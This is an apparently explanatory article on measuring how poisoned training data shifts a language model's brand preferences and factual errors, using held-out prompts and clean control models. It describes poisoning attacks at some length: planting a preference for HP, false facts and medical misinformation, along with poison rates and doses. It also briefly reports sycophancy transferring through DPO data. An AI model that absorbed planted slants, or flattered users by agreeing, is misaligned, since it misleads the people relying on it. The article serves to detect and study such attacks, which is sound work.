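# Measuring preference shift and factual error rates in aligned language models on held-out prompts

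## What is being measured and why

Preference shift is a change in how often a language model favours one product, person or answer over a rival. It can happen by accident or because someone slipped slanted text into the model's training data. Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot whether HP or Epson printers are more reliable, and the chatbot recommends HP. Epson, a consumer magazine or the company that runs the chatbot might want to know whether the recommendation reflects what people generally write about printers, or whether someone tampered with the training data to favour HP. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) deliberately planted such a preference for HP over Epson in models they had trained from scratch.

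The shopper's single answer doesn't show whether the suspect text made the chatbot favour HP. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so the next shopper may get Epson, and HP may simply have better reviews. A tester therefore asks many questions about the two brands, counts how often the answer favours HP, and compares the result with that of a model that was never exposed to the suspect text. The same procedure works for false statements, except that the tester can count wrong answers as errors. People can reasonably disagree about which printers are better, but Mount Everest is higher than Mont Blanc, so an answer that ranks Mont Blanc higher is wrong.

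### How a language model becomes a chat assistant

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To get the probability of a whole answer, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the light of everything before it. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write this out with the chain rule of probability. For an answer y of n tokens that follows a prompt x (the text that the user supplies), it reads:

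P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Such products become tiny after a sentence or two, so researchers work with the logarithm instead. The log-probability of an answer is the logarithm of its probability, and it turns the product into a sum:

log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its probability is their product, 0.01. Its log-probability is the sum of their natural logarithms, about −0.7, −1.6 and −2.3, which comes to −4.6. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the text. If an answer in favour of HP has a log-probability of −4.6 and one in favour of Epson has −6.2, the gap of 1.6 means the model gives the HP answer about five times the probability of the Epson answer. A tester with access to these numbers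 can therefore measure a preference without having the model generate any text.

The probabilities come from training, which for a chatbot runs in stages. In pre-training, developers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the log-probability of an enormous body of text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used up to 5.9 trillion tokens in this stage for *Olmo 3*, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. No human staff could read that much, so the data is an attractive place to hide slanted text. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It may well follow a question about printers with more questions about printers instead of an answer.

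In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the base model further on pairs of instructions and good responses so that it learns to answer. The calculation is the same as in pre-training except that, as Xiao and Zhu explain, the objective includes only the log-probability of the response.

After SFT many developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The older method first trains a separate model to score responses and then trains the language model to earn high scores. DPO skips the separate model. Its data are prompts with two responses each, of which people (or another model) preferred one. For every pair, training reduces the quantity

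loss = −log σ( β × [gain of the preferred response − gain of the rejected response] )

A response's gain is its log-probability under the model in training minus its log-probability under a frozen reference copy, usually the model after SFT. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the reference copy. At the start of training, both gains are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training raises the preferred response's log-probability by 2 and lowers the rejected one's by 3, the loss falls to about 0.47 with β at 0.1. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have the largest effect on its parameters.

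An aligned model is one that has gone through such training so that it acts as a helpful and harmless assistant. Recipes vary. Ettinger and colleagues, for instance, add a last round of reinforcement learning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) followed the Olmo 3 recipe without that round, using 2.1 million SFT examples and then 150,000 DPO pairs. Much of this data is general chat, mathematics and instruction-following exercises, and little of it is likely to compare HP with Epson. We therefore can't assume that alignment training corrects a planted preference by contradicting it. It might still weaken the preference indirectly, so the effect has to be measured.

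Alignment training can also introduce a shift. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user says, to DPO data that looked neutral. Models trained on the data picked up the tendency from the models that had generated the responses. The evidence is narrow because the student models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters and were tested on a single kind of conversation about multiple-choice questions. Still, the transfer was unintended, so a tester who finds a shift should be cautious about concluding that someone introduced it deliberately.

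### The four rates

The target is the entity or answer that the planted material promotes, here HP. The alternative is its rival, here Epson, or the true answer if the question is factual. The treated model learned from the planted material, and the clean model had the same training without it. A held-out prompt is a question that the tester kept out of the planted material and uses only for measurement. A planted falsehood is a specific false claim that someone deliberately put into a model's training data or into the text the model receives with a question.

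- The preference rate is the share of held-out prompts on which the model favours the target.
- The preference shift is the treated model's preference rate minus the clean model's, in percentage points.
- The planted-error rate is the share of held-out factual prompts on which the model gives or favours the planted falsehood.
- The general error rate is the share of factual prompts that the model answers wrongly in any way, planted or not.

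If a treated model favours HP on 14 of 20 held-out prompts and a clean model does so on 11, their preference rates are 70% and 55%, and the preference shift is the difference, 15 points. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, pre-trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters on data in which 0.1% of the tokens promoted one company over a competitor, such as Citroen over Renault. Before any alignment training, the model favoured the target on 71.5% of held-out prompts, averaged over three pairs of companies, while a clean model of the same size did so on 52.5%. The planted text therefore accounts for 19 points, and treating the full 71.5% as its effect would overstate it nearly fourfold.

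If a model has no settled view and must pick one of two names, its clean rate should be near 50%. But a clean model may already have a preference. If it favours HP nine times in ten, planted text can add at most 10 points, however persuasive it is.

A model can have a high general error rate without repeating a planted falsehood. If the planted falsehood is that Mont Blanc is the highest mountain on Earth, a model that always names K2 has a general error rate of 100% and a planted-error rate of zero. Ordinary models also make many mistakes that nobody planted. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, Ettinger and colleagues report a score of 30.9% for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which leaves about 69% of the questions without a correct answer. The nine other open models in their comparison scored between 26.7% and 37.2%. Because such mistakes are common, a wrong answer is weak evidence of tampering, though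 it is better evidence if the model keeps giving the same one.

Even then, the tester needs to know how often the clean model gives the false answer. A question such as whether Mont Blanc or Mount Everest is higher has only one wrong answer, so a model that guesses will give the planted falsehood about half the time. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) describes a related problem with implanting false accounts of events more recent than the model's training data. The clean model already chose the false version fairly often, because the real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, were surprising, and a model with no data on them will tend to answer as if they had not happened.

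The general error rate is used to check whether training damaged the model. If the treated model gives the planted falsehood more often than the clean model but also gets many more unrelated questions wrong, training may have made it worse in general. Part of the rise in planted errors may then have little to do with the content of the planted claim. If the model answers unrelated questions as well as before, the effect is specific to the planted claim.

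### Why the questions must be held out

Training makes a model more likely to produce the text in its training data. If the planted material contains a question about whether HP or Epson printers are more reliable, followed by a reply favouring HP, the treated model will probably give that reply to that question. This shows only that the model has memorised a sentence. It might still recommend Epson to someone who asks about the price of ink.

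Suppose two treated models are both trained on 40 planted questions. One memorises the 40 replies and is otherwise the same as the clean model, while the other comes to favour HP in general. Both score 100% on the planted questions. On new questions, the memorising model scores 55%, the same as the clean model, so its shift is zero. The other scores, say, 85%, a shift of 30 points. Only the new questions distinguish the two models. They are also closer to real use, since hardly any shopper will type a planted question word for word. Slocum and colleagues make the same distinction when they ask whether an edit to a model's knowledge produces "mere parroting" or a deeper change.

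A held-out question about the same two brands, written in the same style, is still similar to the planted ones. A shift on such questions shows that the preference extends to new wordings and new reasons for buying a printer. Such a shift does not measure what Slocum and colleagues call belief depth, which includes whether a model would act on a planted falsehood in the middle of a task or defend it against objections.

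### Who needs the measurement

Researchers who study data poisoning, the planting of malicious documents in a model's training data, need this measurement to tell whether an attack worked. The US standards agency NIST lists data poisoning among the main attacks on generative AI in its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Interest grew when Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pre-trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of documents whatever the size of the dataset. Their result concerns backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a certain trigger phrase, so a general preference for HP may need more documents.

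A general preference also has to be tested differently from a backdoor. With a backdoor, the tester can add and remove the trigger and see how the same model's behavior changes. A planted preference for HP has no trigger and affects every user who asks about printers, so the tester has to compare the model with the clean one. As for motive, Zhang and colleagues point out that companies could profit if chatbots recommend their products.

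Other researchers deliberately implant false facts in their own models so that they know exactly what error the test model contains. Slocum and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. In one case they trained it to treat 450°F as the normal temperature for baking cakes, instead of the usual 350°F. They then measured how often its responses fitted the false temperature better than the true one, which is a planted-error rate. A high rate means the implant worked, which is what these researchers want, but it would be bad news for a developer worried about poisoning.

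Auditors of public chatbots have the hardest position because they test a product that someone else built. They usually cannot see its training data, and they often get only its written answers, without probabilities. They can calculate a preference rate, but they have no clean model's rate to subtract from it, so they need some other comparison to measure a shift. They also cannot be certain that a question is held out, because they do not know what the planted material contained, if there was any.

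Testers first choose the target, the alternative and the clean model. They then prepare the questions, score the answers (by the probability of two prepared answers or by classifying what the model writes), and calculate the shift and its uncertainty. Next, they repeat the measurement before and after alignment training. They test deployed chatbots last, because they have to do so without the clean model.

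## Choosing the target, the alternative and the clean model

Before writing any questions, a tester chooses the answer that the planted material promotes, the rival to compare it with, and the model that will serve as the control. These choices determine the starting preference rate, and therefore how large a shift the test can measure. Zhang and colleagues, who planted the preference for HP printers, chose their product targets at random, always used the false answer as the target in factual questions, and trained a clean model of every size. Their study is worth following in detail, partly because its factual half leaves an important question open.

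### The design of the study

Zhang and colleagues assembled 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs for factual questions. Each product pair consists of competitors in one industry, such as Netflix and Amazon Prime Video, or Fitbit and Garmin. The factual questions have true answers, such as whether Europe or Africa is the larger continent, whether a hippopotamus or an elephant is heavier, or whether Napoleon or Julius Caesar was born earlier. For every pair, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 50 different questions with two replies each, one favouring the target and one favouring the alternative. In one example, the question is whether Citroen or Renault has better roadside assistance programmes, and the two replies are the same sentence with the brand names swapped.

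Of the 50 questions for each pair, 40 went into the planted material, always with the reply that favours the target. The other 10 were held out, for a total of 500 held-out prompts about products and 500 about facts.

The researchers then trained models of 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, using the code and data of OLMo, an earlier generation of the Allen Institute's open models. The poison rate, the share of training tokens that come from the planted material, was 0.1%, or 100 million tokens. After pre-training, they applied SFT and then DPO to every model, using two public collections of conversations, one meant to teach helpfulness and the other safety. The planted dialogues appeared only in pre-training.

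Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model for each kind of attack, so the 0.1% apparently covers all 100 pairs in one model. In that case, each pair received about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the training data. Graf and colleagues planted only one pair per model, so a poison rate of 0.1% in their experiments is a far heavier dose for that pair. Even at a million tokens per pair, each of the 4,000 example dialogues would have appeared several hundred times, because they are only a few dozen tokens long. A model could easily memorise them, so only the held-out prompts are informative.

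### A random target for products

Zhang and colleagues do not explain why they drew the product targets at random, but a little arithmetic shows the use of it. Suppose a clean model favours HP on 80% of questions about the two brands and Epson on the other 20%. If the tester tosses a coin to choose the target, the clean preference rate will be either 80% or 20%, with equal probability, and the average of the two is 50%. The same holds for any pair. If the clean model favours one entity at rate p and the other at rate 1 − p, then

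expected clean rate = ½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½

The p drops out, so the tester does not need to know the model's existing preferences. Over many pairs they tend to cancel.

Picking targets by hand would be riskier because the choice of brands could affect the size of the measured shift. Researchers might choose famous brands without thinking about it, and if the clean model already favours them, the planted text can produce only a small shift. Unpopular brands would leave unusually large room for a shift.

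The cancelling is only approximate, and it improves with the number of pairs. In the worst case, a clean model always picks the same side of each pair, so each pair has a clean rate of 0% or 100%. The average over 50 random targets then has a standard deviation of √(0.25 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, and a clean rate of 45% or 56% would be unremarkable. If the existing preferences are milder, at 70 to 30 in every pair, the standard deviation falls to just under 3 points. With only three pairs, the worst case gives 29 points, so a coin toss offers very little protection in a small study.

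A random draw also differs from real advertising, where a company such as HP would promote its own brand. The average shift over 50 random targets estimates how planted text affects a typical brand in the set. A tester who cares about one brand still has to measure the clean rate for that brand.

### A false target for facts

In the factual pairs, the target was always the false answer. If Zhang and colleagues had chosen it by coin toss, as they did elsewhere, about half of the planted dialogues would have promoted the truth. A clean model already answers that Africa is larger than Europe, so more text in favour of Africa could hardly change its score. With the false answer as the target, the preference rate on these questions is the planted-error rate, which starts near zero for a model that answers correctly.

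A low clean rate leaves more room for a shift towards the target. This room, called headroom, is 100% minus the clean rate. The table shows three situations in which a treated model favours the target on 60% of held-out prompts.

| Type of question | Clean rate | Headroom | Shift if the treated rate is 60% | Share of headroom used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products, random targets | 50% | 50 points | 10 points | 20% |
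| Facts the clean model knows | 5% | 95 points | 55 points | 58% |
| Facts the clean model guesses | 50% | 50 points | 10 points | 20% |

A factual shift of 55 points and a product shift of 10 points can therefore come from treated models that favour the target equally often, so the two shifts alone don't show that facts are easier to plant than preferences. The last column, the shift divided by the headroom, makes the comparison somewhat fairer, but it becomes erratic when the headroom is small. With a clean rate of 90% on 20 prompts, a single additional answer for the target raises the rate by 5 points, which is half the headroom. I would therefore report the share of headroom only next to the clean rate and the plain shift.

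A model card (the short description that accompanies a released model) on the site of FriendliAI, a company that hosts open models, describes a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trained further on a mix of text that included two planted falsehoods, one about baking cakes at 450°F and one about Antarctic geology. The card lists false-belief rates of 65% and 82.5%, against 5% for the base model. These rises of 60 and 77.5 points show how much room a low starting rate leaves, since a rate that starts at 50% can rise by at most 50 points. A model card is weak evidence for the exact numbers, however.

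The false answer has to be plausible, and it has to be false in every setting where the planted material uses it. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) planted falsehoods in models that had already finished pre-training. They used GPT-5 to propose wrong answers to general-knowledge questions and checked by hand that each was credible without being too easy to confuse with the true one. For example, the tiger replaces the cheetah as the fastest animal, and the First World War ends in 1922. A less successful item replaces "puck" with "ball" as the rubber object that hockey players hit back and forth. One planted text for this item, written as a news report, is about a street hockey tournament. Street hockey players often do use a ball, so a model that learns this association from the text has learned something true.

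### A clean model with the same training

For each of the five sizes, Zhang and colleagues trained a clean model without the planted dialogues and put it through the same SFT and DPO. They compared treated and clean models at the same stage. Because the models share the same size, training recipe and nearly all of their data, a difference between them comes from the planted text or from chance variation between training runs.

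Training a second model from scratch is expensive. The cheapest alternative is to assume that a clean model would score 50%, but this can misstate the effect of the planted text. Graf and colleagues reused three of the product pairs, and their clean models scored between 51.3% and 56.5%. Their smallest clean model scored 56.5% after SFT, and a model of the same size with the lightest dose of planted text scored 58.2%. The planted text seems to have added 8 points if the baseline is 50%, but it added less than 2 points over the clean model's score. The assumption is even less reliable for factual questions, where the clean rate might be anywhere between zero and 50%, or higher if the true answer is surprising.

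Another option is to compare the suspect model with a different one, such as a rival company's chatbot. If the suspect model favours HP on 70% of prompts and the rival does on 55%, the 15-point gap might come from planted text. It might equally come from a different alignment recipe or from the rival's training data, which could be a year older or contain more reviews of Epson printers. Graf and colleagues' clean models belonged to one family and varied only in size and in whether they had gone through SFT, yet their rates still differed by up to 5 points.

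An earlier version of the same model is a closer match, but it lacks the training that came between the two versions. Churina and colleagues faced this problem when they gave finished models from the open Qwen2.5 family further training on planted text, so they also gave some models the same amount of further training without the falsehoods. These controls drifted too. Their scores on HellaSwag, a commonsense test in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a short description, changed by −0.15, which the paper calls modest, while their scores on the alignment tests stayed stable. The treated models lost considerably more on HellaSwag, so the falsehoods did have an effect, but a comparison with the starting model alone would have attributed the whole loss to them. This evidence is indirect, since HellaSwag measures general ability and not a preference between two answers. I still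 expect preferences to drift in the same way, especially if the new data contains ordinary text about the products.

The FriendliAI figures have this weakness because the 5% was measured on the base model before its further training. Ordinary drift is unlikely to explain much of the rises of 60 points and more, but it could explain all of a 3-point rise.

Even a clean model with the same training doesn't separate the effect of what the dialogues say about a brand from the effect of how often they name it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the treated model was trained on thousands of dialogues about HP and its fellow brands that were not in the clean model's training data. Random targets help a little, because the planted questions name both entities in each pair. A stricter control would be trained on the same number of dialogues, half favouring HP and half favouring Epson.

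Churina and colleagues came close to this with facts. They further trained models only on texts about the chosen facts and varied the share that were false. When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer in 5–9% of cases. At 50% the figure was 27–33%, and at 90% or more it exceeded 55% for every model size. The texts covered the same facts in each condition, so exposure to the topic alone cannot explain the rise.

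### What the study found

After alignment training, whether SFT alone or SFT followed by DPO, the treated models favoured the target more often than the clean models did, for both products and facts. The planted material had therefore changed how the models ranked answers to questions it did not contain, and alignment training had not removed the change.

The size of the effect is harder to state because Zhang and colleagues report it in bar charts without a table of values. The charts' scales stop at 25 percentage points for the shift and 80% for the preference rates, so the treated models fell well short of favouring the target every time. The researchers saw no pattern that model size clearly explains, and they suggest that incomplete training may be the reason. They also trained all five sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, which complicates the comparison. The smallest model had about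 166 tokens per parameter and the largest had 14, so the larger models were less thoroughly trained relative to their size.

For each held-out prompt, the researchers took the two replies that GPT-4o had prepared and checked which one the model gave the higher probability. If the reply favouring HP was more probable, the prompt counted for HP. The paper describes the result as an increase in the percentage of "model responses" that favour the target, but the models did not write these responses.

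This is a legitimate measure of preference, but it does not measure what users would read. If a model gives the prepared HP reply a probability of one in a million and the Epson reply one in two million, the prompt counts for HP. Yet when a user asks the question, the model might almost always write that both companies make good printers and that the choice depends on the user's needs. A shift of 10 points on prepared replies could then mean that very few more users are told to buy HP. The shift in what users read could also be larger than 10 points, if the model tends to choose one company when it writes freely.

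The paper includes a few written answers. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, the treated 7-billion-parameter model, after SFT and DPO, replied that Texas is slightly smaller, with 121,500 square miles to California's 126,500. Texas actually has about 268,600 and California about 163,700, so the model made up figures that supported the planted claim. This shows that a planted error can appear in an aligned model's own writing, but one example can't establish how often that happens, which has to be measured separately.

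### Ignorance or overwritten knowledge

A second difficulty with the factual result is that the models may not have learned all of the facts that the planted dialogues contradicted, since they saw only about 5% of the text in a full OLMo training run. Planted text that names the Yangtze as longer than the Nile might therefore have taught a model a false answer where it had none, rather than replacing a correct one. Replacing correct answers would be more worrying for a developer whose model has had a full training run, because such a model has already learned more of the facts.

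Zhang and colleagues judged their models to be reasonable approximations of fully trained ones. Their benchmark results make me less confident, at least for the factual questions. Their clean 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% across eight standard tests, while the original OLMo averaged 63% at the same size and 56% even at 1 billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, mostly with four options, the clean 7-billion-parameter model scored 25%, about the same as guessing. These questions are harder than whether Mount Everest is higher than Mont Blanc, so the models may well have learned the most famous facts, but I would be surprised if they had learned all 50.

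The preference shift cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose there are 50 facts with 10 held-out prompts each. For 10 of the facts, the clean model never favours the false answer. For the other 40, it performs at chance, favouring the false answer on 200 of 400 prompts. Its planted-error rate is therefore 40%. Now suppose the treated model's rate is 60%. The table shows two ways this could happen.

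| Model | False answers on 100 prompts about known facts | False answers on 400 prompts about unknown facts | Planted-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0 | 200 | 40% |
| Treated model, gaps filled | 0 | 300 | 60% |
| Treated model, knowledge overwritten | 100 | 200 | 60% |

Both treated models show a shift of 20 points, but one still answers every known fact correctly while the other gets them all wrong.

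Churina and colleagues' experiment tests overwriting more directly, because Qwen2.5 models have had a full pre-training run and the questions concern well-established facts. Before the further training, for instance, their model answered "puck" to the hockey question in every format they tried, and afterwards it answered "ball" to the direct question. Overwriting is therefore possible, but the further training used only texts about the chosen facts, and most of those texts were false in the conditions with the largest effect. That is much more concentrated than 0.1% scattered through ordinary web text, so the experiment does not show that Zhang and colleagues' models lost anything they had known.

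### Screening the facts

A tester can separate the two cases by checking beforehand which facts the clean model reliably gets right. The clean model should be at the training stage the tester intends to measure, which for an aligned model is after SFT and DPO. The tester asks several questions about each fact and keeps the fact if the model answers almost all of them correctly, for example at least 9 of 10. A model that guesses independently on two-way questions would pass this threshold about 1% of the time.

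Real guesses, however, are not independent. A model may favour the more familiar name and so choose Mount Everest over Mont Blanc ten times out of ten, even if it has not learned the height of either. The test should therefore include some questions about which mountain is lower, because a model that only favours "Everest" will get these wrong.

The screening questions should differ from the held-out prompts used for the final measurement, because otherwise lucky guesses distort the result. If the tester keeps only the facts on which the clean model happened to score 9 or 10 out of 10, and then uses those same answers to report its clean error rate, that rate cannot exceed 10%. The model would do somewhat worse on fresh questions. The treated model's answers are not selected for high scores in this way, so part of the apparent shift would come from the selection.

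Some of the problem remains even with fresh questions, because the tester has still selected facts that one particular clean model learned. Another training run on the same data might have missed a few of them by chance. The tester can measure this effect by training a second clean model from a different random starting point. If the second model gives the false answer on 4% of prompts about the screened facts, the tester should expect roughly the same rate from the treated model even without planted text. Screening takes less work in a study like that of Churina and colleagues, which trains an existing model further on the planted text, because the tester can question that model beforehand.

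The tester should fix the list of known facts before looking at the treated model's answers. Facts that fail the check are still useful, because a user who reads that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile is misinformed whether or not the model once had the right answer. The tester can report the shift on these facts separately, as a measure of how easily planted text fills gaps in the model's knowledge.

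## Writing the questions and holding some back

Once the tester has a target, an alternative and a clean model, they need questions. Both models can easily get the same score on a standard benchmark even if one has a planted falsehood, so using a benchmark's thousands of ready-made questions would save work but might not reveal the difference.

### Why general benchmarks can miss a planted falsehood

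Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, mixed false medical articles into The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. The articles covered ten terms in each of three areas (general medicine, medications and neurosurgery), with 5,000 articles per term. The team trained six models of 1.3 billion parameters on poisoned data, at poison rates of 0.5% or 1%, and one model of the same size on clean data. Each was trained on about 31 billion tokens. They also trained models of 4 billion parameters on about 105 billion tokens.

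To look for harmful content, Alber and colleagues gave the models the start of a text, such as the name of a medical concept followed by "treatment" or "risks", and had them continue it for at least 30 tokens. They varied the prompts with synonyms from a medical thesaurus and read hundreds of the passages themselves. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes their finding that 2,000 false articles about vaccines, which made up only one million of 100 billion training tokens, raised harmful content by 4.8 percent. Yet Alber and colleagues found that the models trained on false articles did as well as the clean ones on the benchmarks that developers routinely use for medical models.

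Those benchmarks had plenty of medical content. MedQA, for example, has 1,273 test questions from professional medical exams. But if only five of them depend on a planted claim, and the treated model gets all five wrong where the clean model got them right, its score falls by just 0.4 percentage points. For a model that scores around 50%, the standard deviation from chance alone is about 1.4 points on a test of that length, so nobody would notice the loss. Choosing from listed options is also a different task from writing a paragraph about a vaccine. And a small model that is already close to guessing on a medical exam has little room to score lower.

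Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found no significant differences between their treated and clean models on eight general benchmarks, although the treated models favoured HP and the other targets more often. A test of school science or common sense is unlikely to include a question about printers. Benchmarks are still useful for measuring the general error rate, but measuring the planted-error rate and the preference rate requires questions about the planted claim.

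### How far a question is from the planted text

Suppose the planted text consists of short English dialogues in which a user asks whether Mont Blanc or Mount Everest is higher, and the assistant replies that Mont Blanc is, and that it is the highest mountain on Earth. The table lists test questions from most to least similar to this text.

| What is new | Test question | Answer that fits the falsehood | What such an answer shows |
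|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Which peak rises further above sea level, Mont Blanc or Mount Everest? | Mont Blanc | The model has learned more than one fixed sentence |
| Attribute | On which summit is the air thinner, Mont Blanc or Mount Everest? | Mont Blanc | The model draws a consequence for the same pair |
| Format | Yes/no: Is Mount Everest higher than Mont Blanc? Open: What is the highest mountain on Earth? Fill-in: The highest mountain on Earth is ___ | No; Mont Blanc; Mont Blanc | The claim does not depend on the form of the planted dialogues |
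| Language | Quelle est la plus haute montagne du monde ? (What is the highest mountain in the world?) | Le mont Blanc | The claim does not depend on English words |
| Task that needs the fact but does not name it | A climber wants to stand on the highest point on Earth. Which country should she fly to? | France or Italy | The model uses the claim without a reminder of it |

A question about a new attribute only tests a falsehood if the answer follows from the planted claim. Greater height implies thinner air but not more visitors, so a question about visitor numbers would not test the falsehood. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) similarly tested a planted biomedical falsehood with questions about different aspects of it. For products, the new attribute need not follow from the planted text. A reliable printer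 may well have expensive ink, so if the text praises only HP's reliability and the treated model then also recommends HP for its ink prices, the model has picked up a general preference for the brand.

Changing the question format introduces answering habits unrelated to the planted text. Some models tend to answer "yes", so the answer that matches the falsehood should be "yes" in half of the yes/no questions and "no" in the other half. In multiple-choice questions, the order of the options can affect the answer. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) asked models that had accepted a false answer in conversation to choose among the same four answers in four different orders. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model chose correctly in 2 of 18 cases when the true answer came first and in 13 of 18 when it came last. To correct for order on their medical benchmarks, Alber and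 colleagues averaged each option's probability over all possible orders, and a tester can do the same.

When testing in a new language, it helps to choose one that writes the names differently. "HP" looks the same in a French sentence, and the name alone may trigger the preference. A Chinese question about Mont Blanc shares no letters with the planted English text, so a shift there is stronger evidence that the model has connected the claim to the mountain itself. The comparison is meaningful only if the clean model can answer the question in that language.

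When a task leaves the fact unstated, a wrong answer can have many causes. The model may send the climber to India because it is bad at travel planning. One remedy is to put the false claim in the clean model's prompt, tell it to assume the claim is true, and ask the question again. If the clean model still doesn't send the climber to France or Italy, the question is too hard or too vague to reveal the falsehood. Fermi estimates (rough calculations of unknown quantities) and longer practical tasks can also be used to reveal it.

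The order in the table is approximate. A model might repeat a claim in French and still fail to infer that the air must be thinner. The tester should therefore report a separate rate for each kind of question. An average over all kinds would change with the mix of questions, even if the model stayed the same.

### Reciting a claim and using it

How far a claim spreads depends partly on how the training text presents it. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught invented facts to Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. One was that zorvathine, a made-up metal, melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some models learned from text that repeated the fact in two fixed formats. Others learned from 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences in a short scenario and contrasts with ordinary knowledge.

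The researchers then asked five kinds of held-out question. Recall and paraphrase questions only require the model to state the fact. An application question asks how to make solid zorvathine liquid, and a composition question asks whether a zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A counterfactual question asks how the metal's response to cooling differs from an ordinary metal's.

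O'Neill and colleagues graded each answer twice. Strict grading requires the right conclusion, such as that the vessel would melt. Lenient grading also accepts an answer that states the fact without drawing the conclusion. After training on repeated statements, lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points above strict accuracy. With varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. The models trained on repetition often stated the fact but failed to answer the question. When the researchers extended training on repeated statements from 24 steps to 192, recall and paraphrase accuracy stayed high, but accuracy on the other three kinds of question did not consistently improve.

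The held-out questions may have leaked into the training examples, because the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote both, along with the facts, although in separate calls. Some of the varied examples spelled out consequences, so they may have resembled the application questions. To check this, the researchers trained models on 24 different recall and rewording prompts without any worked consequences. The gap still fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points, so most of the benefit seems to come from variety rather than from having seen the conclusions. However, the facts were invented, and a falsehood that contradicts something the model has learned well may spread less easily.

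If planted text works the same way, a slogan repeated thousands of times could cause a large shift on reworded questions and hardly any on practical tasks. A tester who used only reworded questions would then overestimate the danger to users, while one who used only practical tasks might conclude that the planted text had no effect. Zhang and colleagues' product dialogues are closer to the varied examples than to a slogan, which is some reason to expect their effect to spread to practical tasks.

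A wrong answer also does not prove that the model has lost the claim. O'Neill and colleagues also taught a model twenty facts one after another, then tested it on the first nineteen. Strict accuracy was 1% after training on repeated statements and 46% after training on varied examples. Across three training runs with repeated statements, they found 54 cases where the model failed every question about an earlier fact. Yet in those cases, the sentence stating the fact had typically kept about 69% of the log-probability it gained when the model learned it. Most of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later.

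How well the model retained an earlier fact depended on the form of the later training. In a further experiment, the model kept 44–48% strict accuracy on the earlier fact when the next ten facts came with varied examples, and 8–9% when they came as repeated statements. The form in which it had learned the earlier fact made no clear difference. A planted claim may therefore seem to vanish or survive because of unrelated training. A tester with access to log-probabilities should check them before concluding that the claim is gone.

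### What a change of wording does by itself

A model's answer can change with the wording of a question even if nobody has tampered with its training data. *Knowledge After Collapse* gives an idea of how large this effect is, although the falsehoods in its experiments came from the conversation rather than from training. Dutta and colleagues began with questions that a model answered correctly in two wordings. A simulated user then insisted on a specific false answer, in up to four messages, until the model explicitly adopted it. One part of the study used 115 such cases, 52 from Llama 3.2 3B, 45 from Qwen 3.5 4B and 18 from the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

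For each of the 115 cases, the researchers sent the original question again as a new request, without the conversation in which the model had given in. The models answered 108 correctly. The researchers then changed only the wording of the question, using a held-out version that one language model had written and another had checked, and the models answered 101 correctly.

The model gave 101 correct answers with the new wording because the request no longer included the false conversation. The rewording didn't cause the recovery, since the original wording did slightly better when that conversation was also left out. The falsehood had never entered the model's parameters, so removing the conversation removed it. Starting a fresh conversation does not remove a planted falsehood, because it is stored in the parameters.

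The drop from 108 to 101 is also too small to establish that the held-out wordings were harder. Five of the seven lost answers came from Llama. Dutta and colleagues calculated that a difference at least that uneven would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and they do not treat it as confirmed.

When the false conversation was left in place, the wording seemed to matter more, but in no consistent direction. In one set of 60 Qwen cases, false answers rose from 11 with the original question to 22 with the held-out wording, while in a set of 47 Llama cases they fell from 14 to 8. The corresponding differences in correct answers were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. It is safest to give the treated and clean models exactly the same questions and to write several wordings at each distance, so that the result doesn't depend on a single phrase.

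### Why a random split is not enough

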